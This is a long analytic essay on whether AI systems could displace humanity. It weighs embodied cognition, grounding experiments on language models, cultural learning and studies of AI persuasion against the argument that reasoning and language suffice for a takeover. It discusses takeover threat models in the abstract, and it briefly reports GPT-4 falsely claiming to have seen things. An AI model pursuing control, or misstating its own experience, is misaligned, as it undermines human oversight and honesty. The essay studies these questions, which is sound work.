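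Specialists also struggle with the definition. Shapiro (2007), in *The Embodied Cognition Research Programme*, described the field by its emphasis on the body's role in thinking, and conceded that it was hard to say more than this "vague claim". Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, argue that embodiment does not mean having a body or moving it around. They see no reason in principle why physical movement should teach a system more than other kinds of action, such as joining in people's use of a language. A robot will never turn its light sensors into smoke detectors, because its designers have fixed what it can sense and do. Living things grow and repair their own bodies, die if they fail to, and have evolved new senses. By that standard, a computer program that cannot move might, under the right conditions, be more embodied than a robot that walks and talks.

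Under the loose definition, some existing systems already have most of what embodiment requires. Under Beaulieu and Kriegman's, ordinary robots are not embodied, and giving a language model arms and cameras would not make it embodied. Anyone who claims that machines can never have what a body provides has to choose between these definitions. Mitchell doesn't need to choose, because she claims only that AI is harder than people think.

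### Shaped by the body, partly made of it, or impossible without it

Claims about the body also differ in strength. For example, people probably count in tens because they have ten fingers, so the body shaped human arithmetic. When a child adds on her fingers, they hold the running total, so the body is part of the arithmetic while she counts. The claim that arithmetic is impossible without fingers is much stronger, and it is false because pocket calculators can do arithmetic.

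The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier entry, *Embodied cognition* (2011), covers both of the weaker claims in one definition, which requires the body beyond the brain to play a "significant causal or physically constitutive role" in thinking. But something can cause thinking without being part of it. People soon stop thinking if their heart stops supplying the brain with blood, for example, but few would call the heart part of a calculation. Critics accuse the field of confusing the two by finding that the body affects thinking and then claiming that it is part of thinking.

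Even if the critics are wrong, something can be part of one thinker without being part of every thinker. Otto's memory includes a notebook, and Inga remembers the same address without one. In the same way, the body could be part of human intelligence while a machine got the same results by other means. Only the claim that no intelligence is possible without a body rules out a bodiless rival. (It would still allow a rival with a robot body, if a robot's body is the right kind.)

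A claim about every possible intelligence is hard to support with evidence. Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, attempts something close to such a claim by listing 23 constraints meant to apply to any general intelligence, whatever it is made of. One constraint is that its symbols must connect to something beyond other symbols. Bakshi infers that neither larger models alone nor any single advance in design can produce general intelligence, and makes five predictions that test results could refute.

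Bakshi admits that human intelligence is the only example available. A constraint stays on the list only if any general intelligence would need it and at least two independent fields support it. These rules are sensible, but without a second example, people have to judge for themselves what is necessary and what merely happens to be true of humans. They could confuse the two, as someone who had only seen birds fly might list feathers as a requirement for flight.

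A defender of the strong claim could also make it true by definition, reserving the word "intelligence" for what living bodies do. A machine that planned, persuaded and invented better than anyone would then not count as intelligent, but people would have the same reasons to worry about it.

### Intelligence as success

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter avoid this dispute over the word "intelligence" by defining it by results. They surveyed some 70 definitions and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". On this view, as on Yudkowsky and Soares's, reasoning, planning and learning are means to success, and a machine might succeed by other means.

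In the formal version, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number that measures how well the agent is doing. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, winning a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice and change its guess. The agent's intelligence is then

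Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every μ in E.

- π is the agent: any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, such as the coin game. It includes the goal, because the environment determines the rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that follow computable rules and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
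- K(μ) is the environment's complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Υ(π), the weighted total, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million, so success in the simpler environment counts about a thousand times as much. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to favour agents that prefer simple explanations. Someone who sees the series 2, 4, 6, 8 and predicts 10 seems more intelligent than someone who fits a complicated polynomial and predicts 58, although both predictions are consistent with the data.

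The total is also higher for a system that does well in many environments. Deep Blue earns a high reward in one fairly complex environment, chess, and little elsewhere, so its score is very low. A crude program that records which actions have earned rewards, and usually repeats the best one, would score higher because it could use simple patterns in very many environments. Legg and Hutter could not say how well a person would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses, and they wondered whether some learning programs might compare well with it.

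In this formula, the body is only a channel for actions and observations. Lacking a body counts against an agent only if it lowers V in some environment. So someone who says a bodiless machine is not really intelligent would have to name the goals it fails to achieve.

The measure has serious weaknesses. No computer can calculate K exactly, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the definition unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that the score depends on which abstract computer runs the programs, and that simple environments dominate it. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet they contribute almost nothing to the score.

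That makes it hard to use the measure to predict displacement, which would happen in one very complicated environment. Describing the Earth with its people and institutions surely takes far more than 100 bits. That environment's weight in the measure would then be below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so an agent's success or failure there would barely affect its score. A machine with mediocre universal intelligence could therefore take over the world where one with a high score would fail.

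The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to calling AI systems "superhuman" on the basis of better performance. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) recalls asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio at a conference in September 2023 how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver". She argues that today's systems feel nothing and have no sense of their place in the world, so they fall far short of being human, let alone more than human. She also thinks the word "superhuman" encourages people to value their own agency less.

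Her objection to using the word without qualification is a good one, but the sufficiency argument could be made without the word, by asking who would win a contest for control. Vallor does not claim that AI is safe, and she agrees with Bengio that putting powerful but unreliable systems into critical infrastructure and defence is dangerous. According to a profile in Nautilus, she considers the fear of AI as a malevolent dictator a fantasy and thinks the real danger lies elsewhere.

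### The missing-capacity argument

To show that machines cannot displace humanity, the idea that intelligence is more than the brain needs the support of two further premises. The full argument has three:

- **A.** Intelligence includes more than reasoning and language.
- **B.** Machines lack the rest and will go on lacking it.
- **C.** Displacing humanity requires the machine itself to have it.

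If all three are true, machines cannot displace humanity. Premise A alone implies nothing about risk, as Kelly's squirrel example shows. Squirrels' intelligence includes a memory for acorns that people lack and will probably continue to lack. People still decide whether to cut down the wood, because they can do so without knowing where the acorns are. The equivalents of A and B are true here, but the squirrels are no safer, because the equivalent of C is false.

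The research on embodiment, Gardner's list and Otto's notebook are mainly relevant to A. Someone who supports the sufficiency argument can accept all three, because reasoning and language could be enough to take control without being the whole of intelligence.

Premise B claims that machines lack something now and always will. Tests of current systems can support the first part, but the second needs a reason why engineers could never supply what is missing. Even the demanding kind of embodiment that Beaulieu and Kriegman describe is not clearly out of reach. They want engineers to build machines that have it, and they point to work from the late 1950s by the cyberneticist Gordon Pask. Pask grew metal circuits in a chemical solution and supplied energy to those that responded to vibration. The circuits became sensitive to sound, although nobody had designed a sensor for it. They were very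 different from a living body, but they are evidence against the claim that machines can only sense what their designers planned.

The important word in premise C is "itself". The sufficiency argument assumes that a machine can get whatever else it needs from people or other machines, and C contradicts this. Clark and Chalmers make C harder to defend. Suppose a machine cannot perceive the physical world but can always rely on a network of cameras. If the cameras count as part of the machine's mind, the machine can perceive the world, and B is false. If they don't, a defender of C has to explain why relying on them would be no use for taking control.

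B and C must also be true of the same capacity. Machines may well lack the experience of pain, but they may not need it to rule. They would need people's cooperation, or some substitute for it, but they may be able to win that cooperation. An argument that uses pain to support B and cooperation to support C fails, even if both points are correct. This mistake is easy to make because "more than the brain" covers feelings, bodies, social life and creativity.

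### What people conclude from premise A

People draw at least five conclusions from the idea that intelligence is more than reasoning and language, and each needs a further premise.

| Conclusion | What it needs besides premise A |
|---|---|
| Impossible: machines cannot displace humanity | Machines will always lack a capacity that they would themselves need (B and C) |
| Slower: displacement is further off than many forecasts suggest | Machines need the missing capacity and can acquire it only slowly |
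| Partial: machines take over some activities, but people stay in charge | The activities that people keep include those that decide the course of events |
| Harmless: machines without human qualities pose no serious threat | Nothing can do serious harm without those qualities |
| More dangerous: machines would rule less humanely than people | The missing capacity restrains those who hold power but is not needed to gain it |

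Mitchell's conclusion is closest to the one about speed. The mathematics results since 2021 do not refute her, because she had already argued that problems people find hard can be easier for machines than walking down a crowded pavement. Kelly gives another reason for delay. No intelligence could work out how the human body ages by reading the existing scientific literature, because the answer depends on experiments that nobody has done yet. Slow progress would give people more time to prepare, but it can still end in displacement.

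The partial conclusion depends on which activities people keep. People could remain better than machines at cooking, sport and comforting the sick, but they would no longer make the major decisions if machines controlled credit, law and defence.

Vallor worries about unreliable AI in defence systems. Such a system could kill people without having any human qualities, which directly contradicts the premise that AI needs those qualities to be dangerous. The example doesn't rule out a narrower premise, that a machine without humanlike common sense could not pursue a goal cleverly enough to take control. Mitchell relies on something like this premise when she criticises Bostrom and the AI researcher Stuart Russell for imagining superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals.

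The conclusion that machines would be more dangerous conflicts with the conclusion that they could not displace people. Suppose machines lack empathy. That protects people if taking control requires empathy, but otherwise it removes a possible restraint. Premises A and B fit both cases, so whether the missing capacity is reassuring or worrying depends on premise C.

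## Whether a machine can understand the world without a body

People learn what "heavy" means partly by lifting things, and what "hot" means partly by touching hot things. A program trained on text has only the words to learn from. If such a program cannot understand the physical world, and only a body could give it that understanding, then premise B, that machines lack part of intelligence and always will, would hold for at least this part.

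### The grounding argument

The argument has three steps:

1. Words get their meaning from perception and action.
2. A system trained on text neither perceives nor acts.
3. The words therefore mean nothing to the system, which handles symbols without understanding them.

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated the problem of connecting words to the world by imagining someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads to more Chinese words, and the learner never reaches anything the words are about. Abstract words seem to have meaning without such a connection, because nobody can point to justice. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) summarizes the usual reply that people build abstract meanings out of concrete experience. The meaning of "art", for example, draws on a colourful painting,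 a feeling of awe and a favourite concert.

People can also talk about things they have never perceived. Someone who knows horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from one sentence. But that person already has some words tied to experience, and a system trained only on text has none.

Many current systems also learn from images and video, so the second step no longer describes them. Even for systems that don't, Beaulieu and Kriegman argue that a program without a body can work out cause and effect from a large enough set of relevant observations. A robot might learn faster because it can choose what to try next, but it could still learn without a body. Their argument assumes that someone has recorded the relevant observations, and people write down very little of what they feel with their hands.

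The word "understanding" in the conclusion covers several abilities. The *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, gives the example of a person blind from birth who wants to match a shirt to a pair of trousers. This person has never had the felt experience of seeing red, and lacks the sensory detail needed to tell whether the two garments match. But many people blind from birth know that red is closer to orange than to green, and they can reason about why things have the colours they do. This usable knowledge helps people predict what will happen and decide what to do. A machine might likewise have usable knowledge without felt experience or much sensory detail.

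### The body's part in human language

Psychologists can test whether people get meaning from perception and action. One of the best-known results in favour of this idea was the action-sentence compatibility effect, which Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported in 2002. They asked people to judge whether sentences made sense and to answer by moving a hand towards the body or away from it. People answered faster when their hand moved in the same direction as the action in the sentence, such as towards the body for "Art handed you the pen". In an experiment with 35 participants, the effect was 155 milliseconds, about 9% of the average response time. The proposed explanation was that people understand the sentence by simulating the action, which prepares them to make the same movement.

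In *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (2021), Morey, Kaschak and colleagues, including Glenberg, ran a version of the experiment in 18 laboratories and analysed results from 1,278 participants. No laboratory found a reliable effect. When native English speakers heard a sentence about movement towards them, they took 1,928 milliseconds on average to begin a matching response and 1,929 milliseconds to begin a mismatched one.

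*Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels* offers a partial defence. In almost every laboratory, participants' results form two clusters, one showing the expected effect and the other its opposite, so an average near zero could hide two real effects. This view requires an explanation of why a matching movement would slow some people down. The paper points to the complicated procedure, in which the direction of the answer could change from one sentence to the next. That may be right, but the original theory did not predict it.

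Although one of the most cited demonstrations of embodied cognition has failed, Morey and colleagues warn against abandoning the idea, since brain scans still show activity in movement areas while people process language. This activity could be a by-product of understanding rather than part of it. Injuries provide stronger evidence, because damage to the motor cortex, which controls movement, impairs the processing of action words, as Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) note in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. The body therefore probably contributes to how people understand some words.

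In other brain research, the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues argue that language and reasoning can work separately. Some people who have lost most of their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic and solve logical problems, and in healthy people the brain's language areas respond little to such tasks. This weakens Mitchell's suggestion that human intelligence may be too integrated to divide, and it is a reason not to take fluent language as proof of reasoning in a machine or a person. But the stroke patients learned to reason before their injuries, with both a language and a body, so their cases do not show whether reasoning could develop without either.

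### What people learn without sight

The philosopher John Locke argued that no amount of explanation would enable a blind person to understand colour. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested what such people do know. They gave 20 adults blind from birth, and a sighted group of the same size, cards with the names of 30 animals to sort by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups' sortings had a correlation of 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and 0.35 for colour. (A correlation of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no relation.)

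Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. For example, blind people judged that bats have the texture of mammals and the shape of birds. They did worst on colour, which is harder to infer because nothing about being a bird makes a swan white or a flamingo pink. If they had simply remembered what others told them, they should have done best on colour, because sighted people found it the easiest of the three features to put into words.

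These inferences left out detail. When participants grouped animals by skin, only the sighted ones put hippos, rhinos, elephants and pigs in a separate group. When they ranked animals by size, blind participants agreed with a reference ranking 50% of the time on average, compared with 81% for sighted participants.

Blind people know more about colour than the sorting task suggests. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) found that blind and sighted people both thought two strawberries more likely to be the same colour than two cars. Barratt's summary for the British Psychological Society adds that blind participants could make similar inferences about new objects from their category alone. The blind participants lacked some facts about particular colours but understood how colour works.

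People born blind can still hear, touch and move, so these results show that inference can make up for one missing sense, but not that it can make up for all of them. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues came closer to testing this in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, which included a text-only version of GPT-4. They asked 19 people blind from birth, 59 sighted people and the model to guess how many colours 60 kinds of object would have. Half were things like fairy tale books, whose makers have a reason to use many colours, and the other half were things like instruction manuals.

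Sighted individuals' guesses correlated on average at 0.72 with those of a separate sighted group. For blind individuals the figure was 0.59, and GPT-4's correlation with either group was 0.5. All three gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them. Blind participants explained their guesses by the maker's aims, such as catching a child's attention. GPT-4 explained one of its answers with "Most I've seen", which was false because it had never seen anything. But its guesses still contained information about how the world looks, which it could only have got from text.

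### How closely models match human concepts

Xu and colleagues made a much larger comparison. They took existing ratings of about 4,400 words from thousands of people and had four language models rate the same words. Some questions were about general qualities, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is. Others were about how much people experience it through each of six senses, or through actions with each of five parts of the body. For each question, the researchers tested whether a model's ratings differed detectably more from an individual person's than two people's ratings differed from each other. The table shows the number of questions on which they detected no such extra difference.

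| Kind of question | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General qualities (7) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Senses (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Movement (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models did best on general qualities and worst on movement, as the grounding argument predicts, but they differed greatly from one another. On vision and touch, GPT-4's ratings matched individual people's ratings more closely than those people's ratings matched each other. All four models date from around 2023, so the table is a poor guide to what current models lack.

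The researchers also had to change their question because the models, when asked how far they themselves experienced each thing, kept replying that they had no body. The researchers instead asked how far humans experience it. The study therefore measures the models' knowledge of human experience, and a high score is not evidence that the models have such experience themselves.

Training on images seems to help. GPT-4 and Gemini learned from pictures as well as text, and Gemini from video too, whereas GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned from text alone. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the questions most closely related to vision, and how closely a question related to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement. For Gemini over PaLM, the figure was 26%. Images may not explain all of the improvement, because the newer models differed from the older ones in other ways and the companies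 disclose little about training. Even with training on images and video, Gemini still failed to match people on any question about the senses or movement.

Training on human judgements narrowed the gap further, still without a body. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's sensory and movement ratings. They then compared which words the model and people treated as similar, and found that the correlation had risen from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58 for English words, so the model had learned more than a list of answers. But when the researchers put the training into a question-and-answer format, the model's ratings improved only slightly. The model may have learned more about how people fill in rating scales than about the things they were rating,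 because knowledge it could use in the world should depend less on the format of the training.

Newer models still give different associations for abstract words than people do. Chlapanis and colleagues asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, for four properties or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the answers into types, such as feelings or word associations, and compared how often each type came up for each noun. The best model's correlation with people was 0.37, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. The models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did, and larger models did no better.

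The models did much better when the researchers asked them directly how strongly each of 751 nouns relates to things like colour, emotion or movement. The best model reached 0.76, against about 0.89 for people, and here larger models scored higher. So the models have much of the relevant information, but when they answer freely they don't use it as people do. This may matter for writing a novel, but it matters less for many other tasks, such as legal work, where associating "justice" with "court" instead of with anger doesn't make someone worse at the job.

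None of these studies tested a model that had learned by acting in the physical world. Xu and colleagues suggest that systems such as RT-2, which connects vision and language to a robot's actions, could supply some of the missing experience. They say the results on movement may be poor because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body, or because people write about it less. Practice with a robot should help in either case. But if the problem is that people write too little about movement, better descriptions would also help, and the machine would not need a body.

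### Arguments that no machine could do it

Some writers think that machines fall short in principle, however well they match people's ratings. Bruiger (2018), in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, denies that a robot with cameras and arms is embodied. On this view, embodiment is a history of relations with an environment that develops through natural selection, and engineers may be unable to duplicate it. This again makes the claim true by definition, without identifying anything that a machine lacking such a history could not know.

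Bruiger's essay also claims that modern societies value language and formal reasoning so highly because these skills help people dominate nature, other creatures and other human groups. If so, this supports the sufficiency argument, because machines are acquiring the part of intelligence most relevant to displacing humans, even if it is a small part of what brains do.

The mathematician Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith have a separate argument, which applies to machines with or without bodies. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, claim that mathematics rules out any AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* condenses the argument to three premises:

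1. To build such an AI, engineers would have to emulate in software the kind of system that produces human intelligence.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex, dynamic system.
3. Nobody can model complex systems mathematically in a way that lets a computer emulate them.

Landgrebe and Smith list seven features of systems that are "complex" in their sense, according to a review by Simon (2023). For instance, a steady supply of energy keeps these systems from settling into equilibrium, their boundary with their surroundings keeps changing, and they are chaotic, so small differences at the start can become large ones later. Forecasters can't predict next year's storms by measuring today's air more carefully, because weather is chaotic and any error in the measurements grows.

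Saba (2022), in a review also called *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, considers this perhaps the strongest argument ever made against human-level AI. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects to the third premise. He thinks Landgrebe and Smith show only that the task is impossible in practice with current mathematics and have not ruled out other kinds of theory.

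The first premise is weaker still. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without emulating his brain, and developers train language models without first writing equations that describe a mind. Evolution produced human intelligence without modelling anything. The difficulty of emulating a brain is therefore an obstacle to copying one, but it does not rule out other designs.

In Simon's account, Landgrebe and Smith's argument also covers complex systems in the environment, so a machine might fail because it could not model the economy or a conversation well enough to cope with them. But people can't model these systems adequately either. Central bankers miss recessions, and nobody can predict a long conversation word for word. If intelligence required such models, people would not be intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that people cope because they are complex systems themselves, but this assumes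 that no other kind of system could cope, which is what they set out to prove. And to displace people, a machine would only have to handle the world better than people do.

### A failing pump

Suppose an engineer asks a machine to diagnose a fault from a written report. A pump that lifts water from a tank is delivering less than usual and crackles as if full of gravel. The pressure at its inlet has dropped, but its bearings are cool. A likely cause is a blocked strainer, the mesh that keeps dirt out of the inlet pipe. Even cold water boils if the pressure is low enough, and the vapour bubbles crackle when they collapse inside the pump.

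Engineers express the available pressure as a height of water. The atmosphere supplies about 10 metres. If the pump sits 3 metres above the tank and friction in the pipe costs 1 metre, 6 metres remain. Say the pump needs 4 to keep the water from boiling. If the blocked strainer costs another 3, then

10 − 3 − 1 − 3 = 3,

which is too little, so the water boils and the flow falls.

A machine that has never heard gravel can do this calculation, because the engineer has already described the sound in words and experiencing it would not change the answer.

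Sensory detail missing from an engineer's report could change a machine's diagnosis of a faulty pump. If the report said only "noisy", the machine could not determine whether the pump was crackling or grinding, and grinding would suggest a worn bearing. A mechanic standing next to the pump would hear the difference. But a human expert who had only the report would have the same problem as the machine, and both could solve it by asking the engineer or requesting a recording.

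The most serious failure would be a lack of usable knowledge. Suppose the machine has read that boiling in a pump sounds like gravel but does not grasp that running the pump faster makes the boiling worse. It might advise the engineer to restore the flow by speeding up the pump, which could wreck the pump. Asking for more readings would not help, because the machine would not know what they meant.

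Pumps are an easy case because engineers have written a lot about how they fail. An unfamiliar machine, or one that nobody had inspected, would be a harder test of whether a system can work out how things behave. Someone would also have to clean the strainer, which takes physical skill rather than diagnosis.

Premise B is therefore most secure as a claim about feeling, which matters least to this kind of task. Machines may never feel anything, and none of these experiments could detect it if they did. They still seem to lack sensory detail, especially about movement, but images and further training have already reduced that gap, so it is hard to argue that it is permanent. Rating studies reveal little about usable knowledge, because a model can know that people associate "kick" with the foot without knowing where a kicked ball will land. Current machines may well have serious gaps in usable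 knowledge. To show that they always will, a defender of premise B would have to identify some fact about how things behave that a machine could not learn from text, pictures, sensors or trial and error. Neither the grounding argument nor Landgrebe and Smith's identifies one.

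## Whether machines lack the social abilities that made humans dominant

Some anthropologists think humans dominate the planet more because they learn from one another than because they are clever. An engineer who can tell a blocked strainer from a worn bearing, for example, learned the difference from someone who had also been taught it. If these anthropologists are right, premise 1 of the sufficiency argument, that humans came to dominate through shared reasoning and language, needs at least a change of emphasis, and a machine might reason superbly yet lack the capacity for social learning that made humans powerful.

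### Clever brains or shared knowledge

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, describe two rival explanations of human success. John Tooby, Leda Cosmides, Steven Pinker and others hold that people occupy a "cognitive niche". In their view, people can invent the tools, traps and weapons that suit wherever they live because they reason about cause and effect, and learning from one another makes this easier. Boyd and colleagues reply that nobody is clever enough to invent everything needed to survive in even one habitat. They argue that people succeed because they copy what earlier generations learned, often without understanding why it works, and occasionally improve it.

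If humans are simply cleverer than other apes, young children should outperform them at every kind of task, but if humans are specially equipped to learn from others, young children should be ahead mainly at social tasks. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward as it moved or pulling in a reward with a stick. The six social tasks included copying a solution that someone had just demonstrated, following a person's gaze, and working out what a person had tried and failed to do.

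On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and the orangutans about 59%. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right, and both ape species got between 33% and 36%. The chimpanzees beat the children at using the stick and at adding quantities. Guessing would get a third or half of the answers right on some tasks, so the percentages themselves mean little. But the pattern fits the cultural explanation much better than the idea of a general human advantage.

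The social tasks may have favoured the children, because the experimenters were human and the apes had to read another species' gestures, though they had grown up in close contact with people. Later experiments have also raised estimates of what chimpanzees can do. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes some in which chimpanzees knew an object had gone but looked in anticipation at the place where someone wrongly believed it to be. The children's social lead may therefore be smaller than it appeared in 2007. Neither point explains why the children had no lead on the physical tasks, but their age might. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the results are weak evidence of how adults of the two species compare.

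Stranded explorers show how adults fare without local knowledge. Henrich (2016), in *The Secret of Our Success*, uses the case of Robert Burke and William Wills, who became trapped along Cooper's Creek in the Australian interior and could not fish or hunt there. The local Yandruwandha people gave them food, including nardoo, a clover-like plant. As the National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills* explains, nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys the vitamin thiamine. The Yandruwandha removed the enzyme when preparing the plant, but Burke and Wills ate it raw, developed beriberi and died. Their companion John King was living with the Yandruwandha when a relief party found him in September 1861.

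Boyd and colleagues tell a similar story about Sir John Franklin, whose two ships became stuck in the ice at King William Island in the Arctic in 1846. His men had a large library and food for three years, but all of them died, mostly of starvation and scurvy. The Netsilik people had lived on the island for almost a thousand years, and the name of its main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and he and his crew survived.

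Lead from tinned food may have poisoned Franklin's men, and he had far more men to feed than Amundsen did, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge. The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a better case. In the 1820s an epidemic killed the older members of the group, who knew how to make its tools, and custom required the survivors to bury the tools with their owners. For about 40 years the group had no kayaks, fishing spears or bows. People remembered these things and would have benefited from them, but could not work out how to make them again. Around 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island brought the tools back, the Polar Inuit adopted them immediately, and the population grew. The Polar Inuit had lost the knowledge of how to make the tools, although they still lived in the same environment and were no less intelligent than before the epidemic.

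Individual reasoning can even lead people to abandon useful practices. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, which people remove by long soaking and toasting. Amounts too small to taste can still cause serious harm over the years, so a clever cook who judged by taste might skip half the work and think she had improved the method. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* uses this example and argues that a population of people with modest intelligence, inventing and selecting ideas over generations, can produce things far more sophisticated than any single genius could.

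The cultural explanation also fits the timing of human success. *Trust and Cooperation* notes that civilization has changed dramatically in roughly the last 10,000 years, partly because people changed how, and how widely, they cooperate. Genetic evolution is too slow to explain much of that change. Ernest Davis asks why earlier growth in brain size brought so little power. The reason may be that our ancestors had not yet accumulated much culture to work with.

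These points count most against Bostrom's version of premise 1, which attributes human dominance to cleverer brains. They hardly affect Harari's version, because he already thought that language matters mainly for getting strangers to cooperate, and because language carries much of what one generation passes to the next. Premise 1 still holds if the emphasis is on the word "shared".

### A newcomer that has read everything

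If the cultural explanation is right, a single brilliant machine is less formidable than it seems. It would resemble Franklin's crew, who were capable and well supplied but did not know how to live in the Arctic. People discovered much of what they rely on through generations of trial and error, which harder thinking could not have replaced.

But training a language model on text is a form of cultural learning, and it covers more text than any person could read. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, see such models mainly as a way for people "to take advantage of information other humans have accumulated". Boyd and colleagues' own paper describes how the Inuit layered their boots, strengthened short bows with sinew and waited at a seal's breathing hole. A model can learn this in training, along with much else that has been published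 about the Arctic.

A machine would inherit less of what people never write down. Boyd and colleagues say they left out most of the details needed to make and use the tools they describe, and the case of the Polar Inuit shows how little a general idea of a kayak helps someone build one. A machine that relied on written culture alone might know a great deal about a workshop or a ministry and still miss what its staff learn by watching one another.

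Machines have an advantage over humans in passing on what they learn. A kayak maker may need years to train an apprentice, who will never know exactly what the teacher knew. Developers can copy a trained model like any other file, and each copy has everything the original learned in training. Copying also makes it unlikely that a skill will be lost, as can happen when an epidemic kills the only people who have it. What one copy learns later, during a job, does not automatically reach the others, but that copy can leave notes for them, and developers can train the next model on its results.

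Copying a model, however, reduces the variety that cultural evolution depends on. People try different things and imitate what works, whereas a million copies of one model will tend to try similar things and share the same blind spots. They could adopt a bad method everywhere within a day, as quickly as a good one. Using several different models would restore some variety, though less than exists among people who grew up in different places and learned different trades.

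Inherited culture gives machines much of what made humans powerful, but people also had to deal with one another. That takes at least four things: working out what others think, persuading them, cooperating with them, and being someone they trust or obey. A machine could be good at one of these and lack another entirely.

### Reading other minds

Psychologists call the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend "theory of mind". In a well-known test for children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne moves the marble to a box. The child then has to say where Sally will look for it. To answer "in the basket", the child must keep what Sally believes separate from what is true.

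Language models began to pass many written versions of this test around 2023. That is weak evidence, because textbooks and websites describe the story so often that a model could have learned the answer without following the reasoning. Testers can check for this by changing a detail. If the basket and the box are made of glass, Sally will see the marble when she returns and look in the box. Some models of 2023 gave the usual answer to altered stories like this. Correct answers to altered stories are stronger evidence, but the writer has still picked out who saw what. In a real negotiation, nobody provides that summary, and people conceal what they know.

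The tests also have little to do with how people use mind-reading. Some researchers think it evolved for outwitting rivals, others that it evolved for learning from people who know more. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner* compared the two ideas by having children play a game about sharing resources. Children who could use their insight into a partner either to learn or to manipulate used it to learn, even when that meant giving something up. If mind-reading evolved for learning, machines need it less, because they can learn from text without a teacher. They would need it mainly for dealing with people, so how well they persuade or deceive people is more informative than how well they do on these tests.

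### Persuading strangers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a person or an AI, without being told which. These conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

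The table shows the average change each group of human persuaders produced relative to the control group, and how much larger the AI's effect was.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
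| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI's lead over the coached debaters was measured within one experiment. Its lead before coaching, measured the same way, was 6.0 points, but the debaters' improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated ability as high as the AI's average.

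In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for that charity for seven years. The canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

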